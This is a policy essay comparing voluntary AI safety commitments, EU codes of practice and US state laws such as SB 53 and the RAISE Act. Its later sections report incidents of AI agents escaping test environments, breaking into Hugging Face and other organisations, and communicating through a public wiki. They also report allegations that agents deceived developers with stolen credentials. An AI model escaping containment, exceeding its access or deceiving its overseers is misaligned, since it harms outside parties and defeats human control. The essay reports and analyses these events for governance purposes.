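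Language models did much of the coding for this study and all of the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A company can also weaken its policy's text because it has learned something, or without changing its practice. But outsiders who want to hold a company to its policy can rely only on the text.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

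Anthropic's original policy made the most ambitious promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

The third major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest for models that could help expert-backed teams create weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model have safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. For its own models of this kind, it promises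 protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use.

Anthropic's main reason is that one company's pause might make the world less safe. If careful developers stop while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

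Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. It said the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but the laboratory trial was inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Anthropic also said the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company, since the research organisation RAND had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

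It offered more disclosure in place of the pause. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

Many close observers were not persuaded. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a widespread view that Anthropic had broken its commitments and that promises from any AI company now deserve little trust. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause whatever others do is valuable mainly when others continue. Anthropic withdrew that promise because it expected them to continue.

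Anthropic was open about the main change, and Stelling and colleagues credit it with explaining its reasoning extensively in public, but it was less open about the rest. Zhu counted 86 significant changes in this revision and found no indication of 27 of them in Anthropic's account. One of the 27 removed a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, which was the largest.

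### Early promises and easy exits

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point out that in 2023 no legislature was close to requiring a pause. Anthropic's policy appeared more than two years before California's law on safety frameworks took effect in January 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for that law and for others in New York and the EU. The writing and publishing of safety policies has roughly followed the path Wildeford describes, from company practice to law.

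Anthropic may also have promised more because it could change its mind. A company's lawyers would probably have objected to an enforceable duty to stop training under conditions nobody could yet define. The policy left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined, so in 2023 the promise required little of the company, and nobody knew what it would eventually require.

Segerson and Miceli's model, in which a firm weighs the cost of a voluntary measure against the threat of a mandate, helps explain the timing of the withdrawal. The firm in the model decides only once, but a company that can rewrite its policy can decide again whenever circumstances change. By 2026 the promise had become less attractive to keep, because Anthropic expected the levels above ASL-3 to be far more expensive and a federal mandate looked less likely.

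Legally binding rules can be revoked, as Biden's executive order was. But a law would have applied to Anthropic's competitors too, which would have removed the main reason it gave for withdrawing. Anthropic seems to agree. In its new policy, Anthropic says that outside bodies overseeing all relevant developers would probably be the best way to carry out its industry recommendations, and an appendix contains commitments that apply only if competitors make similar ones.

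Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections when it dropped its pledge to pause, and promised to maintain or improve them. It had already paid to develop them and knew it could run its business with them in place. The pledge to pause had never stopped a training run, so nobody can say whether Anthropic would have honoured it. Withdrawing it may make new pledges less likely, because a company gains less from making a pledge if it expects the public to discount it.

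## European codes of practice for online platforms and AI, 2018 to 2026

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because no law required it to keep that promise. A company can also refuse or leave one of the European Union's codes of practice, but it must still obey a law on the same subject. The EU had no such law when its code on disinformation began, but adopted one later.

### A disinformation code without a law

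In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the Code of Practice on Disinformation. They promised, among other things, to keep adverts away from sites that spread falsehoods, label political adverts, remove fake accounts and help researchers. The European Commission describes this as the first time the industry agreed on self-regulatory standards against disinformation. But a panel of media organisations, consumer groups, fact-checkers and academics found no measurable objectives or means of enforcement in the draft and said the code was "by no means self-regulation".

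In early 2019, before the European elections, the companies sent the Commission monthly reports. The Commission complained that the reports described new policies and tools but gave no benchmarks for judging them. In its 2020 assessment, it found that companies applied the code unevenly across countries, defined important terms differently and gave researchers too little data. A platform could, for example, report removing millions of fake accounts without saying how many had targeted a particular country or how many it had missed.

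The Commission asked for a stricter text, and 34 organisations signed one in June 2022. It had 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, and large platforms had to report every six months with figures for each country. But signatories could choose which commitments to accept, so two companies might have promised very different things.

By then EU legislators had agreed on the Digital Services Act (DSA). It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to elections and public debate. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

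Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The European Commission said Twitter's first report under the 2022 Code of Practice on Disinformation, in February 2023, was short of data and gave no information on its work with fact-checkers. Twitter left the code that May. The code had no penalty for leaving, so the Commission could only point out that the Digital Services Act would apply to Twitter from August. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million under the Act for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. These legal duties would have applied even if X had stayed in the code, so the fine was not a punishment for leaving.

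### What changed when the code came under the Digital Services Act

The signatories asked for the code to become a formal code of conduct under the DSA (Hermanns, 2025, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*). The Commission and a board of national regulators agreed in February 2025, and the change took effect on 1 July. According to disinfocode.eu, the signatories' website, the text stayed the same apart from technical amendments and small changes to the preamble.

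The main change was that independent auditors now check whether large platforms kept their commitments under the code, as part of the annual audit the platforms already had to pay for under the DSA. If the auditors find a failure, they recommend a remedy, and the platform has a month to adopt it or explain why it won't. The European Commission also says that fully following the code may count as an appropriate way of reducing risk under the DSA.

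The Commission still cannot fine a platform just for breaking the code. It would have to show that the platform had breached the DSA, perhaps using the broken commitment as evidence. Signing the code does not protect a company from such a finding either. Agence Europe reported that when a similar code on hate speech came under the DSA, the Commission said taking part "does not in itself presume compliance".

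Companies could reduce their commitments before auditors began checking them. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments and would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos. Democracy Reporting International, a research group in Berlin, found that by 2025 the large platforms had dropped nearly a third of the measures they had signed up to in 2022. Over the same period the number of signatories rose from 34 to 42, according to ANCOM, Romania's communications regulator, so a count of signatories would suggest that adoption had grown.

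It is hard to say how much protection the public lost. Google had not been putting fact-checks into its search rankings, so part of what it gave up was a commitment it wasn't keeping. But if the commitment had stayed in the code, auditors would have had to report Google's failure to meet it.

The audits may also be weak. Stephan Mündges, who coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, told Tech Policy Press that the DSA leaves platforms "wiggle room" to set the benchmarks that auditors use. Some fact-checkers get money from platforms and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but the criticism is plausible, because an auditor who can only check whether a company met its own target can say little about whether the target was too low.

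### How experts drafted the AI code

The EU's AI Act backed its code of practice with binding duties from the start. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The Act leaves most of the detail on how to do this to the code, which it required the Commission's AI Office to organise. If the code had been late or inadequate, the Commission could have written binding common rules itself.

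Thirteen independent experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose AI, and about a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment. After three drafts, the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months late. IAPP reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told companies the code was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". Corporate Europe Observatory objected that model developers had received privileged access to the drafters through separate workshops.

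The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter covers the use of protected works in training. Both are for all developers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has systemic risk.

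A developer that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework, like the frontier safety policies several companies already had, and give it to the AI Office. For each model, it must examine at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must decide in advance how much of each risk it will accept, then test the model and compare the results with those limits. If a risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back.

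*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the code's examples of safeguards, including filtering training data, monitoring users' prompts and the model's answers, and giving vetted users access first. The developer sends the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale in the EU, and in most cases must also have outside experts test it.

The code is most precise about reporting incidents. The Act says developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets deadlines for an initial report, counted from when a signatory learns that its model was involved: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. But signatories write their own definitions of acceptable risk, so two companies could both follow the code and reach different decisions about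 similar models.

### What a signatory gains

Only following harmonised standards gives a developer a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A developer may "rely on" the AI code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) incorrectly says that following the code gives a presumption of conformity.

The remaining advantages of signing are practical. The AI Office will mainly check whether signatories do what the code asks, so they know roughly what questions to expect. The Commission also has to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that they compare those methods with the code and explain any gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information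 and access to their models. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that signatories will benefit from "increased trust".

A developer deciding whether to sign already faces a mandate, unlike the firm in Segerson and Miceli's model, so it compares two ways of meeting that mandate. Suppose the code's additional demands would cost a developer €2 million more than its own method, but defending that method to the AI Office would cost €3 million. The developer should sign, even if it would have done none of this voluntarily without the Act.

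### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories. Anthropic also signed. The European Commission's current list has 21 full signatories, down from 28 in an earlier version. The eight no longer listed are all small organisations, and one other signatory has joined.

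Some companies signed despite objections. Google warned that the code and the Act could slow the development of AI in Europe, and that some requirements might expose trade secrets.

Meta refused to sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also pointed out that dozens of large European companies had asked the EU to delay the Act. The Commission promises signatories more legal certainty. Both could be right, because a company that signs has a clearer idea of what the AI Office wants, but the office can also hold it to a detailed text.

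Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI said part of the code promoted AI safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". The company must prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the major Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed the code.

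Meta stayed in the disinformation code when that code came under the DSA, but refused to sign the AI code. Musk's companies left the disinformation code and signed the most demanding chapter of the AI code. The companies seem to have reacted to what each code would require of them. The voluntary label does not explain their choices, since both codes were officially voluntary.

### Enforcement since August 2026

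The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk systems did not postpone these dates.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Commission's powers. The Commission can demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model in the EU. Before issuing an order, it will usually talk to the developer, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. A developer can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing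 access to a model.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented theft of their models, how much access they gave outside testers and how they monitored use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. She did not name the companies, and said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some.

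The requests followed incidents involving AI agents over the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could if necessary "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

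OpenAI's reporting to the Commission has been uneven. It filed reports on the Hugging Face attack and on agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. But according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI had signed the code, which sets specific deadlines for such reports, so signing did not ensure that it followed the code. The duty to report already applied in May, but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

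In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had also received information requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents they provided voluntarily insufficient. The following month the Commission asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents, their effects on the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter urging the EU to use its full powers, from model evaluations to fines. As of early December, the Commission had not announced a fine or a recall under these rules.

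One legal obstacle is that the Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and several of the incidents happened during tests. The Commission says developers' duties cover a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is a product law built around putting things on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested checking whether companies had kept their commitments under the code, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents.

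The code can describe duties during development more clearly than the Act does, which could help the AI Office ask better questions. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. If a court held that the Act did not cover an incident during testing, a promise in the code would add little legal force.

Staffing is another constraint. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said in July that the AI Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget.

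### Is the AI code voluntary?

The Commission calls the code voluntary because developers may meet the Act's requirements in other ways. This is accurate, and xAI chose to sign only part of the code. But many people would take "voluntary" to mean that a company can decline and do nothing, whereas a developer covered by the Act must still meet its requirements if it doesn't sign.

The industry complains that even the choice of how to comply is narrower than it sounds. In Meta's view, the code adds obligations that legislators never passed. There is also some support for the claim that the code affects companies that don't sign it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, writes that the AI Office expects developers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another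 way". The Act requires compliance only with its own duties, which is a lower bar if Meta is right that the code goes beyond them.

The AI Office could reasonably argue that it needs a benchmark, and that one drafted by independent experts is better than one it invents for each company. It would still have to accept a different method that met the Act's requirements. "Optional method of meeting a legal duty" would describe the code more clearly than "voluntary code", though companies might then have seemed less generous for signing it.

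Refusing the code will prove burdensome if the AI Office asks Meta for much more evidence than it asks of signatories with similar models. Virkkunen did not say whether Meta was among the companies that received requests in August, and Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked.

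## State AI laws that enforce companies' own safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026

California lets each large AI developer write its own safety rules, makes it publish them, and can fine it for breaking them. The state adopted this approach in a 2025 law. The senator who wrote it had also written a stricter bill, which the governor vetoed a year earlier. The EU instead asked independent experts to write one code for all developers of general-purpose AI.

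### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Eight of California's members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls this an unusual intervention in a state bill. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, while small models could be just as dangerous (Kiowa County Press).

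The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts convened by Newsom, then published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and others can check what they disclose. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow this advice. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the bill as a "transparency requirement for the largest AI companies". Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

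The table compares SB 53 with the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a written safety plan | Required | Required | Kept |
| Follow that plan | Required | Required | Kept |
| Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Required | Not required | Dropped |
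| Be able to shut a model down fully | Required before training | Not required | Dropped |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Required from 2026 | Not required | Dropped |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Mostly weakened |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Mainly employees who work on serious safety risks | Narrowed |
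| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | Reduced |
| Damages and court orders for the state | Available | Not available under this law | Dropped |

SB 1047's largest fines applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the fine for a first such violation could have reached $50 million, fifty times the maximum under SB 53.

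Most of the leading developers also became less hostile.

| Developer | Position on SB 1047 | Position on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it before it passed |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Wanted companies that followed EU or federal arrangements to count as compliant; later asked for a stronger law |
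| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step after Newsom signed it |
| Google | Opposed it | Belonged to trade groups that opposed it |

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had supported SB 1047.

### The new description or the lighter content?

Wiener changed the description and the content together, so nobody can measure their effects separately. Most of the evidence points to the content.

SB 53 leaves out small models, as SB 1047 did, although Newsom had complained about that omission. Its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It is also a state law, although OpenAI had wanted federal rules instead. But SB 53 dropped SB 1047's duty of care and most of its liability. It kept the core requirement to publish a safety plan, which the leading developers had already promised to do at the Seoul summit in 2024. In Segerson and Miceli's terms, complying with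 SB 53 cost them little more than they were already spending.

Companies also kept fighting over the bill's text after Wiener had settled on the transparency label. The July version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened the bill. Winshell's later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), describes late amendments that reduced the number of employees the bill protected. The industry would have had little reason to seek these changes if the label had satisfied it.

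In June 2025 the New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fine was $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace much of it with provisions modelled on SB 53. The bill kept its name and was still openly about safety, so a gentler label can't explain why she signed it.

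The word "transparency" may still have made these laws easier to defend. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the generally pro-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" on the grounds that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That reason concerns what the laws require rather than their label, but a conservative institute might have found it harder to endorse the same law as "AI safety regulation". Brookings describes the information that SB 53 produces as "infrastructure" for future policy. The label seems to have won over few opponents in Washington, where the law immediately became a top target, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

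"Transparency law" is also an incomplete description of SB 53, which can penalise a company for not carrying out its published plan. A pure transparency law would only require the company to publish the plan.

### How SB 53 works

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer above the revenue threshold must first write a safety framework. The law lists the topics it must cover, including how the developer judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, reduces that risk, secures its model weights, uses outside evaluators, and handles the risks of using its models internally. A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or specify which tests the developer must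 run.

The developer then publishes the framework, leaving out trade secrets and details that could help an attacker. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It sends California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. If it significantly changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

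Once the framework is public, the attorney general can sue the developer for not following it and seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The same penalty applies if the developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, so a customer or a hacked company would have to sue under some other law.

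### One skipped test under three kinds of rule

Suppose a developer's policy promises that outside experts will test every new model to see whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The experts need three more weeks, but a competitor is about to launch, so the developer releases its model without the test.

If a developer skips a test that it promised in a purely voluntary policy, it has broken its word and may face bad publicity, but nobody can fine it. It could tell critics that circumstances had changed and then rewrite the policy.

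Skipping the test violates SB 53, and the attorney general doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone relied on the promise. The report published with the model should help expose the skipped test, because the developer has to say what outside evaluators did, and a false answer could be a second violation. But a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a three-week head start could easily be worth a $1 million fine. The developer could also have lawfully avoided the violation by removing the promise before the release and publishing its reasons.

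Under deception law, the attorney general would have to show that the developer's statements were likely to mislead. That would be fairly easy if the developer had announced that outside experts tested all its models. It would be harder if the policy said only that the developer "aims to" arrange such tests. A judge might also dismiss a phrase like "industry-leading safety" as puffery, as one did with some of SolarWinds' security claims.

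California's general law against unfair competition, which covers deception, sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53. Total penalties can still be large because courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh. A judge can also order a company to change its practices.

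### Does the law reward vague promises?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that promises to run a specific test by a specific date takes on much more legal risk than a competitor that promises only "appropriate evaluations."

The first public accusation under SB 53 involved unclear wording in a company's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded companies on their Seoul commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman had said that this was the first model to reach the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project thought that level required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own, but OpenAI thought they were necessary only if the model could also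 work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53, and Fortune later added that the company considered the framework's wording ambiguous. California's justice department would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

OpenAI's reading may well be right. But a company that writes its own rules can benefit from writing them ambiguously, because a judge may be reluctant to fine it for following one of two reasonable interpretations.

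Developers can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The voluntary policy contained the promise to pause training, which Anthropic dropped two months later. This separation has a public benefit, since a company may be willing to try new commitments if a mistake won't bring a fine, but the most important promises may also be the hardest to enforce.

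SB 53 limits vagueness somewhat. A framework that leaves out a required topic breaks the law, and a company can't honestly describe its risk thresholds if it has none. Vague policies were common before the law existed, as Stelling and colleagues found when they scored them in 2025, so SB 53 cannot be their only cause. No study has yet isolated the law's effect by comparing the same companies' commitments before and after January 2026. Such a study would have to separate that effect from the changes several companies were making for other reasons at the time.

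California still has to decide how much detail to expect in companies' frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with twelve co-authors, lists this among the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years, along with which companies to cover and how officials should sort through incident reports. The report defends SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that legislating early may entrench bad rules but waiting may leave people unprotected. It argues that by making companies disclose evidence, the state can learn what later laws should require. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped to lead the group that recommended "trust but verify" and now works at Anthropic. The report therefore partly defends its own contributors' idea, though it also says California needs better evaluation of models and fuller reporting of incidents.

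As the AEI report claims, mandated transparency holds developers to their safety commitments, but only to those they choose to put in their frameworks, and only for as long as they keep them there.

### Audits in Illinois and oversight in New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks, as in California, but have only 72 hours to report a serious incident. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office to assess these developers and publish annual reports. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already enforces cybersecurity rules for banks. Its permanent staff may notice framework violations that a busy attorney general would miss.

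Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the same time. Unlike the California and New York laws, it requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares future AI auditors to accounting firms, which investigate and verify a company's accounts.

An audit could catch the skipped biological test even if the company's own report concealed it. But AI audits may be weaker than financial audits, because financial auditors apply detailed standards that their clients did not write, while much of an AI auditor's work will be checking a company against its own framework. A European fact-checker saw the same weakness in audits of online platforms.

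There are also few agreed qualifications for AI auditors. In 2026 California passed laws to certify independent ones. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* points out that no model is yet audited under these laws, and that the state has until January 2029 to start its registry of auditors. By then Illinois's audits should have been under way for a year.

Other states may follow. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already noted that state bills were moving from liability towards transparency, partly because of the dispute over SB 1047. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, although the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

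### Laws that cite the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Other state AI laws refer to voluntary guidance that companies did not write. In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, which, like NIST's cybersecurity framework, has no pass mark. It groups an organisation's work into four functions: "govern" (policies and responsibilities), "map" (identifying a system's context and possible harms), "measure" (testing and tracking those harms) and "manage" (deciding what to do about them). A hospital using AI to read scans might map the danger of missed tumours, measure how often the system misses them in different groups of patients, and manage the problem by having a doctor check every scan.

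Fryc explains in *Incentives or Obligations?* that states have attached very different consequences to outside standards. California and New York ask frontier developers only to disclose how they take such standards into account. Montana requires companies that use AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that considers such standards.

Texas makes compliance with the NIST framework part of a legal defence. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain deliberate misuses of AI, such as encouraging people to harm themselves. A company can escape liability if it both substantially complies with NIST's guidance for generative AI, or another recognised framework, and discovers the violation through its own internal review.

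Colorado's 2024 AI Act went furthest. Companies using AI for important decisions, such as hiring, would have had to run a risk programme aligned with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something similar. Following such a framework would also have helped their defence against the state's attorney general. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, and that March Fryc reported that a state working group had proposed a revision with no references to outside standards. Colorado had pioneered this use of the NIST framework but was preparing to drop it before any company could have relied on it in court.

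Legislators in other states continued to propose similar rules. A Washington state bill would presume that companies following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 comply with the law, much as the EU does with harmonised standards. A New York bill would let the state's attorney general decide which standards count.

Fryc argues that these frameworks are becoming "de facto legal requirements" through the standard of care in negligence law, even where no statute mentions them. The older cases behind this principle concern products such as cars and tyres, and courts have so far had few chances to apply it to the NIST AI framework. Judges have also refused to accept compliance with industry standards as proof of good faith when a manufacturer resisted safer designs to save money, or knew about a remaining danger and failed to warn people.

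### An incident that SB 53 did not cover

Models still in internal testing carried out the Hugging Face break-in, which preceded the EU's questions to OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho, though it looked like an obvious case for the new law. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company can be serious without meeting either test.

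SB 1047 would probably have covered the incident. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would then have had 72 hours to tell the state. Wiener says Newsom should have kept the original draft. He has a good argument on this point, because the purpose of reporting near misses is to learn from them before a disaster. This doesn't mean SB 1047 would have prevented the incident, and SB 53 could have included a lower reporting threshold without reviving SB 1047's liability.

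On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, writes that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to seek changes. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

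This proposal would have covered the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI defined serious incidents as conduct that could both bypass another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. An agent that took over someone's computers to do its own work, without accessing confidential information, might fall outside that definition. OpenAI also made the proposal after a public embarrassment, when a stronger law was likely anyway and the company had an interest in shaping it. The proposal would still have bound OpenAI's competitors, including those less willing to disclose their incidents.

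### The attorney general's suit

In August, without waiting for an amendment, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents'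 summer hacking spree*, highlights the further accusation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. None of these allegations has been proved in court.

The complaint cites two older laws on its first page, the unfair competition law and the public nuisance law, and does not cite SB 53. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, lists each claim, and none is based on SB 53.

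- **Misleading statements:** Bonta alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. This claim also covers the agents' own alleged deception, such as using stolen credentials, which Bonta attributes to the company.
- **Unfair conduct:** OpenAI allegedly developed highly capable models without safeguards that matched the risk. This claim does not depend on anything the company promised.
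- **Public nuisance:** the agents' break-ins allegedly interfered with other people's use of their property, and OpenAI's testing allegedly endangers anyone with a device connected to the internet.

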